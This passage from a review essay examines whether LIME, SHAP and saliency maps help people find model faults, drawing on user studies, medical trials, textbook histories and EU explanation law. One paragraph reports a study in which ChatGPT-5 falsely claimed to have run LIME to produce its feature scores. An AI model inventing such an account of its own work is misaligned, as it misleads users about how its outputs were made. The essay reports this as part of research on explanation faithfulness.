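With two of the methods, people did rate the faulty model lower, and most said that the maps did not highlight what they expected. Yet some still recommended it. People rejected models with other faults, such as those trained on wrong labels, much more firmly, but mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could have seen without a map. Adebayo and colleagues add that people might rely less on the predictions in a task where they have no prior knowledge.

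The maps contained more information than the participants used. In a separate test without people, the researchers put all the birds in a training set against the sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal in them, and most of the 15 attribution methods, which included LIME and SHAP, gave the background a lot of weight. The methods did not help reveal wrong labels. When the researchers flipped a tenth of the training labels, the maps for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the maps from a network that had learned its correct label, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

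The researchers in these tests knew what the shortcut was, but an engineer who receives a finished model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took X-rays of children's hands, added a hospital's tag only to those of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate age from them. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

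A saliency map can help an engineer who already suspects the tag and looks at an X-ray that has one. On the hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps also highlighted tags that a network ignored. On a set of dog photographs, the gradient map's similarity to the ideal was 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that didn't, so a highlighted tag wasn't proof that a network relied on it.

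The 2022 study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Only some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale, and this time a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
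|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a model depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes, so it can test for a named shortcut directly. Participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they used TCAV and had been given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective without a warning. The table shows that SmoothGrad did help slightly without one, since it lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a tester who gives a model a 3 probably won't stop its release.

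The shortcut also has to be visible in one part of the image. When the researchers blurred the background of the X-rays instead of adding a tag, all the saliency methods struggled, even when the user knew about the blur. A heat map shows where something is, and blurring a region doesn't change its location.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It finds that explanations often contain a lot of information about a model's reliance on an unknown shortcut, but in forms that people often can't perceive. If that is right, software that compares many explanations might detect shortcuts that a person looking at a few explanations would miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues had some success with this approach when they sorted their heat maps by computer.

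### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) gave attribution methods an easier problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They retrained an image network so that 12 triggers each produced a particular wrong answer. The triggers were small patches, textures spread over the whole picture, or everyday objects. A smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a fork made it answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

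The researchers then took pictures that contained a patch and checked whether 16 attribution methods highlighted it. Most of the methods struggled to do better than an edge detector. The test involved no human users, and the result depends on the measure. When Casper scored the methods by the average difference between the map and the true outline of the patch, most usually beat the edge detector, but all except one nearly always scored worse than a blank map. A blank map does well on this measure because a patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers only 8% of a picture of 224 by 224, and the blank map is correct about the other 92%. A map could score worse than that and still draw someone's eye to the patch.

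An engineer who didn't know about the smiley face would first need a picture that contained one. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) similarly criticizes studies that show participants only examples with the bug, because somebody has already done part of the search. Casper and colleagues also tested feature synthesis tools, which need no starting example because they generate pictures that produce a chosen output. These tools did better despite having less information, though the researchers still saw much room for improvement.

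### What data scientists did with SHAP

With tables of numbers, people have to work out from the scores whether something is wrong, because there is no visible tag to point at. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists and machine learning practitioners at a large technology company try to do this. The data were census records from 1994, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants had SHAP charts for a boosted-tree model, and the other six had an inherently interpretable generalised additive model (GAM). The researchers built in six problems that data scientists had described in earlier interviews.

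On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, with any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as identifying one. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, which doesn't require SHAP. Only one noticed that the same type of federal job appeared under three names. Four noticed a problem with age. The researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average, and the predictions jumped at that age. One participant saw the jump and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The study had no group without a tool, so it can't show how many problems the charts helped people find.

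Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, which suggests that they read the charts. But they were about as willing to deploy it as people who had seen the correct charts, and few in either group voiced suspicion. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deployment.

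Some participants trusted SHAP because other people used it. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Some practitioners in the disagreement study reasoned in much the same way.

GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. The two groups used different models, so the difference may not be due entirely to SHAP. Readable models also didn't prevent over-trust, since the participant who accepted the jump at 38 was using a GAM. Kaur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, in which too much detail about a model could lead people to follow its mistakes.

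### Brain scans and chest X-rays

Doctors rarely have to audit a whole model, but a heat map might help them decide whether to believe its prediction about a particular scan. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the maps point to the right place by comparing seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten common conditions. All seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but it fell furthest behind the radiologists on small abnormalities with complex shapes.

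As with the collapsed lungs described earlier, this shows that a doctor can't treat the bright area as an outline of the disease, but it doesn't prove that the maps were unfaithful. The study didn't measure whether doctors with heat maps make better diagnoses.

A more favourable report, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026), describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases. The design and number of participants match those in a preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues,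 2024), which almost certainly describes the same trial.

The main figure in Yesil's report is an odds ratio of 1.84 for diagnostic accuracy. For a doctor who reads 80% of scans correctly unaided, that would mean a rise to about 88%. But the ratio compares correct annotated advice with no AI, so it includes any effect of the prediction alone and leaves out cases in which the AI was wrong. Yesil also compares annotated advice with plain advice on how useful participants found it, and the difference is small.

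The preprint does report that annotations made doctors less likely to reject correct advice, especially in difficult cases with bleeding. Doctors often rejected such advice when they were unsure, and this hurt their performance more than accepting wrong advice did. The benefit is useful in a hospital, but it is different from helping doctors catch the AI's mistakes. It is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a mark on the right spot would help a doctor see the blood even if the model had reached its answer in some other way.

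An earlier experiment has a similar limitation. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors who weren't radiologists did better when arrows pointed to the relevant area of a chest X-ray. But all the advice was correct, so a doctor who believed every arrow would have scored well.

### More convincing, whether right or wrong

Researchers can separate persuasion from error detection by reporting the results for correct and incorrect advice separately. Khanna, Wang and colleagues did this with 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions for money. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the average effect is

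```
p × 4.3  −  (1 − p) × 4.6
```

Explanations would improve average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 52% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the improvement would be 2.5 points. Reporting only the average would make the explanations look like a success, even though the students would have become worse at noticing the AI's errors.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment that included Grad-CAM. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with and without an AI that classified ten of them correctly. Each participant saw either a prediction with its confidence or a prediction with one kind of explanation. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

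| What the AI provided | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The heat map changed the results by less than one point in either direction, so it barely helped or harmed these users. The written explanations, which came from the early vision-language model GPT-4V, helped the most on average but also did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

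Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Unaided, the doctors' first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. A prediction alone helped at least as much as a prediction with any of the explanations. Wrong advice barely reduced the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise. Medical students followed the AI more often on the same task, which supports this interpretation. But the doctors' unaided accuracy was also so low that wrong advice could not have reduced it much.

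In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians start with a diagnosis and check the explanation against their training, while other people use the explanation to form an opinion. This resembles the debugging studies, in which people did best when they already knew what to look for. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer, because seeing it first tended to make people defer to it more. But this effect was not statistically significant for the general public, and the order made no clear difference to final accuracy.

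Some explanations help experts more than a prediction alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with only the AI's prediction. The system was designed to give explanations in terms dermatologists use, which a standard heat map doesn't do. The gain is modest, and because it is an average, it could come from dermatologists accepting more correct advice rather than catching more mistakes.

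To help people catch mistakes, an explanation has to look worse when the model is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays, found that explanations helped when they were accurate for correct diagnoses and inaccurate for wrong ones. Inaccurate explanations made people doubt correct diagnoses, and accurate explanations made them accept wrong ones. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps have no mechanism for making an explanation less accurate when the model is wrong. A faithful map of a wrong prediction may highlight the lungs as neatly as a map of a right one. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* found that Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the network was more confident. This pattern could help a doctor discount uncertain predictions, but the confidence score already does that, and the pattern would not expose mistakes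 that the network makes with high confidence.

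## Did the textbooks change when the criticism came?

The methods, the criticism and the first books on explainable AI appeared within months of each other, so we need exact dates to tell whether textbook authors ignored the criticism or finished writing or revising before it was published.

Zachary Lipton posted *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* in June 2016, four months after the LIME paper. He argued that researchers called models "interpretable" for several different reasons and often didn't say which one they meant. He warned that people who judge explanations by how satisfying they are may end up with plausible but misleading ones. He also pointed out that a saliency map describes a model at a single input, so changing one pixel might produce a very different map. He even questioned models that people usually regard as readable, since a linear model with a huge number of features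 can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The paper contained arguments but no experiments, so it would have taught a survey author to be careful without showing which methods to leave out.

### Which came first?

The table gives the month each work first appeared, which for most papers is the month of the preprint. The last entry, LMU Munich's *Limitations of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2020), is a book about how such methods fail. Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation are older than anything in the table.

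| Date | Methods | Criticism | Surveys and books |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | LIME | | |
| June 2016 | | Lipton | |
| October 2016 | Grad-CAM | | |
| March–June 2017 | Integrated Gradients, SHAP, SmoothGrad | | |
| October–November 2017 | | Ghorbani and colleagues; Kindermans and colleagues | |
| February 2018 | | | Guidotti and colleagues, preprint |
| April 2018 | | | Hall and Gill's booklet |
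| May–June 2018 | | Nie and colleagues; Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | |
| August–September 2018 | | | Guidotti and colleagues, journal version; Molnar, version 0.5; Adadi and Berrada |
| October–November 2018 | | Adebayo and colleagues; Rudin | Molnar, versions 0.6 and 0.7 |
| February 2019 | | | Molnar, version 1.0 |
| Late 2019 | | Slack and colleagues | Springer's collection; Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |
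| February 2020 | | Kumar and colleagues | |
| July 2020 | | *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods* | |
| October 2020 | | | LMU Munich's book on limitations |

For saliency maps, some criticism came before codification. Ghorbani and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues published before every survey and book in the table. The sanity checks came too late for the 2018 surveys, but four months before the first finished version of Molnar's textbook, which left saliency maps out. However, the preprint by Guidotti and colleagues appeared only about three months after the paper by Kindermans and colleagues. A long survey takes more time than that to write, so Guidotti and colleagues may have chosen their list of methods before they could have read the criticism.

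Some texts covered LIME before the criticism came, and others after. Guidotti and colleagues catalogued it in their survey in February 2018, and Hall and Gill taught it in April. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published their stability tests in June, early enough for the journal version of the survey and Molnar's book to take them into account.

The claim fits SHAP best. By the end of 2018, SHAP was in a major survey and in Kaggle's free course, and the only critical test of it in the table by then was by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. A year later, Slack and colleagues showed how to fool it, and in 2020 Kumar and colleagues questioned what its scores mean. The impossibility theorems for attributions came in 2022, and the results of Günther and colleagues came in 2025. SHAP's theorem about fair division may have delayed this criticism by giving people a reason to trust the scores without testing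 them.

### How Molnar's book changed

Molnar's textbook shows one author's response over several years. Ecosyste.ms' *bit*, a catalogue entry for another programmer's copy of the project, includes a copy of the contents page from 14 October 2018. The page lists eight methods that work on any model, and all except LIME have a section called "Disadvantages". The LIME chapter may have mentioned weaknesses elsewhere. By version 1.0, four months later, Molnar had added a list of disadvantages for LIME. The current edition's *References* include the paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.

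In version 0.7, of 21 November 2018, Molnar added the warning that Shapley values require independent features, 15 months before Kumar and colleagues published their longer account of the problem. Lundberg and Lee had stated the independence assumption in 2017, but as a step in simplifying a calculation, where it is easier to overlook than in a list of drawbacks.

The book's changelog gives the dates of numbered releases, but new chapters often went online earlier. The October 2018 contents page already includes a chapter that the changelog lists under version 0.6, released on 2 November. The changelog also lists the SHAP chapter and the start of the neural network section under the second edition of March 2022, but KDnuggets' *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) already listed "Neural Network Interpretation" among the book's main parts in April 2021.

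That list gives only the main headings, so it doesn't show whether the saliency chapter was online yet. The chapter discusses a 2020 paper, so Molnar can't have finished the present text before then. The chapter can't have been new in the third edition, because the only two method chapters Molnar added there cover other subjects. It therefore probably first appeared between 2020 and March 2022, at least a year after the sanity checks. The textbook seems to have covered saliency maps and their main criticisms together from the start.

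Molnar criticizes saliency maps bluntly in the chapter *Saliency Maps*. He applies the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM to three photographs. One shows a greyhound beside a copy of the textbook. The network correctly classifies the photograph as "greyhound", with a probability of 35%, but Grad-CAM highlights only the book. In another, the network misclassifies an octopus as an eel with a probability of 70%, and the Grad-CAM map is even harder to interpret. Molnar explains that nobody has a correct explanation to compare these maps with, so a reader can at most reject the obviously senseless ones, and even that without much confidence.

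The chapter reports the findings of Ghorbani, Kindermans, Adebayo and their colleagues, then a 2020 finding by Richard Tomsett and others that the measures researchers use to evaluate saliency maps are themselves inconsistent. Molnar calls this a "very unsatisfactory state of affairs" and asks researchers to stop inventing saliency methods and work on evaluating them.

Molnar announced the third edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning* in the newsletter *Mindful Modeler* on 13 March 2025. According to the preface, its new "tips and warning boxes" are meant to help people interpret models correctly. The saliency chapter gained two boxes, but its overall assessment did not change. One box warns that the choice of reference image has a large effect on the explanation, and the other tells readers always to check an explanation with several methods. The second piece of advice may not help much,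 since most of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed already did this and had no shared way to resolve disagreements between methods.

The chapter cites no criticism from after 2020, so readers don't learn that Yona and Greenfeld disputed the sanity checks, as did Binder and colleagues. It also makes a small mistake in listing the plain gradient among the methods whose explanations changed when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the data. Gradient maps passed that test, and the chapter itself says that the two networks had the same gradient.

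Another old mistake remains in the third edition's *Introduction*. Molnar lists the wolf classifier that relied on snow among real models with hidden flaws, and says that none of these flaws lowered performance on the test data. Like the survey by Guidotti and colleagues, the chapter leaves out that LIME's inventors made this classifier bad on purpose.

The third edition corrects an error in Molnar's own examples. Several chapters had explained models that predict cervical cancer from a patient's risk factors, using data that were in the book by October 2018. Molnar found that the outcome was coded the wrong way round, which reversed every interpretation, and he replaced the data with measurements of penguins. It isn't clear from the changelog when the error began, but the reversed explanations evidently looked plausible enough to get into a widely used textbook.

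### What other books and courses teach

Researchers near Molnar made the weaknesses a subject of their own. The LMU Munich book grew out of a seminar in the summer of 2019 in the statistics department where Molnar was a doctoral student. It examines LIME and four methods that describe a model's general behaviour, and warns that they may fail in four situations:

- the model combines features in ways that don't simply add up;
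- the features are strongly correlated;
- the model doesn't represent causal relationships correctly;
- the user has chosen poor settings for the method.

Its preface doesn't mention Shapley values or saliency maps. In September 2020 Molnar, Giuseppe Casalicchio and Bernd Bischl listed several problems that the field had to solve before it could succeed in science, including correlated features, causal interpretation and uncertainty. Their abstract, published by the Munich research centre MCML, adds that the field had no rigorous definition of interpretability that its members accepted. So a year and a half after finishing the first version of his textbook, Molnar was saying publicly that some of the foundations were missing.

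*Interpretable AI*, a practical book for programmers, has a chapter, O'Reilly's *Saliency mapping*, that teaches Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed the parameter test. The chapter is also meant to explain the methods' weaknesses and how to run sanity checks on them. A draft of it, Manning's *Saliency Mapping*, calls saliency mapping "a great tool". The draft's outline has a section for each family of methods but none for the sanity checks, which are presumably covered in the section on which method to use. A student who works through the whole chapter should be able to learn that two of its methods are unreliable, but one who only copies the code for Guided Backpropagation might not.

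Patrick Hall, who co-wrote the 2018 O'Reilly booklet, later co-wrote O'Reilly's *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*. Its chapter *Explaining a PyTorch Image Classifier* covers inherently interpretable image models before post-hoc explanations and calls such models the "best hope for truly explainable results", giving the example of a network that compares parts of a mammogram with typical cases. This is close to Rudin's position and is the clearest sign in any of these books that the criticism changed what authors recommend, though the chapter still goes on to teach post-hoc methods.

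University teachers present the same criticism in different ways. One seminar in Cambridge's 2024–25 course on explainable AI focused on the paper by Adebayo and colleagues. The slides describe both randomisation tests and list two weaknesses, that the paper covers only images and few network architectures. They don't mention the objection that the task itself can make a correct saliency map look insensitive to the model.

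At Northeastern University, Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, teaches Integrated Gradients as a "principled decomposition" of a prediction and presents critiques in a later section. Bau reports that gradient-based maps look nearly the same after the top layer of a network is given random weights, while Grad-CAM's maps degrade at once. This makes the result sound worse than it was. A student at Northeastern would conclude that gradient maps in general fail, but the plain gradient passed and Guided Backpropagation failed, as Molnar's chapter explains. Bau also observes that Grad-CAM has no simple theoretical justification and that people use it because it works in practice. Integrated Gradients has much more theory behind it but did worse in the same test, so a method's theoretical support doesn't predict how it will perform.

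In 2025, a University of Washington course used *Explaining Predictions*, a chapter originally written for a book on deep learning in chemistry. The chapter trains a network to predict whether a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, will destroy red blood cells, and then explains one prediction with the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Shapley values. It judges the Shapley values the most accurate because the other three methods show a pattern that someone who works with peptides wouldn't expect. This tests the explanations against chemistry, but they are supposed to show what the network computed. If the network had learned something chemically wrong, a faithful explanation would also show a pattern that a peptide expert wouldn't expect.

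The only numerical check in the chapter is that the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average. An explanation can pass this check and still reveal little about how the model behaves, as the example of the two lenders with identical scores showed. None of the sections on these four methods mentions randomising the weights. The chapter does tell students to write that the model predicted the destruction of blood cells because of a particular amino acid, not that the amino acid caused it. It also calls Shapley values "an excellent choice" for describing the importance of features, yet a few pages later the author admits to having "moved away from feature importance" because such explanations aren't causal, give no guidance on what to change and often add confusion.

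### Did practice follow?

The warnings don't seem to have displaced the methods, though direct figures on their use are scarce. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, reprint a chart of GitHub stars for ten explanation methods, but a star shows only that a programmer has bookmarked a package. They call SHAP and LIME the "two most widely adopted techniques", and *From XAI to Stories* (2026) uses the same words. The second paper supports the claim by citing the 2018 survey by Guidotti and colleagues, which doesn't mention SHAP. Researchers apparently now repeat this claim without checking it. It may well be true, but these papers are weak evidence for it.

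Recent papers do pass on the warnings about LIME. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, has a paragraph on when not to use it. It explains that the results depend on how LIME draws its altered copies, that a badly chosen neighbourhood can capture noise, and that a linear model may misrepresent a highly non-linear one. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for monitoring explanations in companies, describes instability as built into LIME. It credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola with showing that the same prediction gets different explanations in repeated runs. Their main measure compared neighbouring inputs instead, so the warning is correct but the account of the evidence is again inaccurate.

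SHAP usually gets a more favorable description, although *TRACE* cites the work of Slack and colleagues against it. The healthcare guide describes SHAP's scores as easier to verify than LIME's because they add up to a known total. This is the same weak check as in the Washington chapter. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) lists both methods among "state-of-the-art local explainers" and describes SHAP as highly accurate but slow. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses Shapley values for their theoretical advantages and lists LIME's drawbacks in an appendix.

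The evidence on stability doesn't always favour SHAP. In the fairness paper's comparison, SHAP was more stable than LIME, but *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both highly unstable on a neural network, meaning that their robustness scores were below 50%. For census data, the average score was about 18% for LIME, 14% for SHAP and 85% for DeepLIFT. If researchers chose methods by this kind of evidence, DeepLIFT should be becoming more popular relative to the other two, at least for neural networks.

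The methods have lasted partly because they are convenient. Zia and Malik say LIME remains popular because it works with any model and is faster than exact SHAP. The fairness paper says LIME is slower, but it compares LIME with versions of SHAP built for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees. The two claims can both be true, and most users can find a version of one method or the other that runs in a reasonable time.

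Established methods also tend to stay established. Researchers who invent a new explanation method need something to compare it with, and reviewers expect to see SHAP and LIME, so even papers that favor a new method add to the number that mention the old ones. Molnar explains in the third edition that the book covers established methods because nobody could keep up with all the new ones. This rule is sensible for a reference book and protects students from passing fashions, but it keeps methods in the book because they are widely used, when their use is partly a result of being in the book. Molnar reports that instructors use the book in their classes and data scientists rely on it in their daily work, so the effect may be large.

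A better reason to keep the methods would be that the alternatives are worse. An inherently interpretable model is an alternative for many problems with tabular data, but nobody can build one that matches a large language model. Users can instead ask the language model to explain itself, which takes almost no effort. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested whether such explanations are more trustworthy than post-hoc ones. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. If a model decides that a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 are different cameras, an attribution should give the model numbers high scores and the words "full-frame" a low one.

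They used three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1-8B), ten datasets and three styles of prompt. To measure faithfulness, they removed the highest-scoring parts of each pair of records, from the top 10% up to the top 90%, and recorded how well the model still matched records:

```
faithfulness score = area under the curve of matching performance
                     against the share of top-scoring parts removed
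```

If the explanation has found what the model relies on, performance collapses early and the area is small, so a lower score is better. Post-hoc methods scored below 0.1 almost everywhere, while the models' own explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.32. Those explanations also changed with the prompt. When Teofili and colleagues asked for the same explanation in different ways, the feature rankings often had a correlation between 0 and 0.5.

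When the researchers asked the models how they had calculated their scores, ChatGPT-5 usually answered that it had run LIME and gave LIME's formula. It hadn't run LIME, and in several answers it said the numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not carried out the full procedure. The method Llama named changed from record to record.

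The comparison supports post-hoc methods in general more than it supports LIME or SHAP, because Teofili and colleagues tested neither in its plain form. They used three methods designed for matching records, one of which, LEMON, builds on LIME. The faithfulness test also favours these methods. It removes words and measures the effect on the model's output, and LEMON finds important words in a similar way, by masking or replacing them. Han and colleagues had already shown that a method does well when the test alters the input in the same way. Teofili and colleagues also asked for changes to a record that would reverse the model's decision. The changes proposed by another method, CERTA, always worked, but CERTA finds them by altering records until the decision flips.

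Post-hoc methods are also expensive, because they have to run the language model again for every altered copy. Teofili and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that first asks the model which features mattered and then tests only those. It was nearly as faithful as the full post-hoc methods and used between a tenth and a hundredth as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. On this task, such a test is a better guide to what a language model relied on than the model's own explanation. But the models' explanations were partly invented, so beating them is a low standard, and it doesn't answer the objections to LIME and SHAP on tables and images, where people usually use them.

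## Has the law come to rely on these methods?

European Union (EU) law now gives people several rights to an explanation of an automated decision, but none of the three main provisions names LIME, SHAP or saliency maps. The methods appear below the level of legislation, in a British regulator's guidance and in advice to banks. A method named in a law would be harder to remove than one recommended in an online textbook, which Molnar could change by uploading a new chapter. Changing the law takes a vote, and companies may already have built their systems around the method by then.

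### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose how it had reached its result. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected everything it had not yet disclosed, and lost in 2019. It still disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the article requires.

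The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found her not creditworthy even for €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the firm should disclose the formula and CK's value for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same formula produced in the six months before and after her assessment, so that CK could check the explanation.

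In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". Scholars still disputed this when Guidotti and colleagues wrote their survey. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", however complex the calculation. Sending the customer only a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

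The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The LIME and Grad-CAM papers describe a trade-off between faithfulness and readability, but the Court now requires both. It doesn't say how to measure whether an explanation matches the model.

The Court suggests that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the firm to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. SHAP doesn't provide that information. The lender described earlier accepts people who have both a steady income and a clean record, or neither. An applicant with a clean record but no steady income scores 0, and SHAP gives each feature −1/4. The SHAP scores don't show that a steady income would have raised the result to 1. The lender can find this out by running the model once on the altered application.

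Such an answer is also limited, because it describes only one altered application and, as the theorems on informative explanations show, may reveal nothing about others. But it correctly answers a question the applicant is likely to ask.

### Two newer rights and a moved deadline

The GDPR right covers decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing. Two later laws also cover decisions in which a person takes part.

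| Provision | Which decisions | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | the procedure and principles actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | significant ones based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems | the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, Article 18 | credit assessments that use automated processing of personal data | an explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and a review of the decision |

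*Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers cases where a loan officer reads a model's score and then refuses the loan. It entitles the applicant to an explanation of the score's role in the bank's procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. The bank could describe that role accurately without explaining how the model calculated the score. Whether the "main elements" include the features that mattered most is open to interpretation. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

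It isn't clear when people can start using Article 86. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) that the amendment of July 2026 left this date in place. However, Article 86 depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the European Union has postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the main duties for high-risk systems. These sections will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

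Under a transitional rule, the amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules start only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the rule means a private bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. The GDPR right would remain, but only for fully automated decisions.

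The Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026, so courts have had almost no time to interpret it. It may be more useful to borrowers than Article 86, because it doesn't depend on the high-risk classification.

An advantage of these laws' general wording is that nobody has to amend the GDPR if researchers discredit an explanation method. Even moving the AI Act's deadlines required an agreement between the European Parliament and the Council, which they reached less than a month before the original date. If the Act had named a method, removing it would have required the same procedure.

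### Where LIME and SHAP do appear

In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, wrote guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI research. A copy dated 20 May 2020 already lists an annexe of "supplementary models" for explaining black boxes (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2020). The table in ICO's *Annexe 3* gives the purpose and limitations of each method, including LIME, SHAP and sensitivity analysis, the gradient calculation behind the simplest saliency maps. The limitations listed for LIME include the lack of a clear way to define the neighbourhood. Those for SHAP include the amount of computation required and the assumption that features are independent.

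These warnings are much the same as those in Molnar's textbook, and the reading list in ICO's *Annexe 4* includes both that book and Rudin's paper against explaining black boxes. This is the clearest sign that textbook accounts of these methods reached a regulator, along with the criticism. ICO's checklist *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* also has organisations confirm that such tools "will not give us a full picture" and that the organisations convey this limitation.

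The guidance is not a law, and a company can comply with data protection rules without using any of the listed methods. Still, a compliance officer can more easily defend choosing a method that the regulator describes than one it doesn't. The ICO is now reviewing the guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which it wrote with The Alan Turing Institute, but it attributes the review to a data law passed in June 2025, not to new research on explanations. Molnar has published two new editions of his book since the guidance came out. In *Explainable AI Policy*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider argue that policy guidance should now challenge post-hoc explanations.

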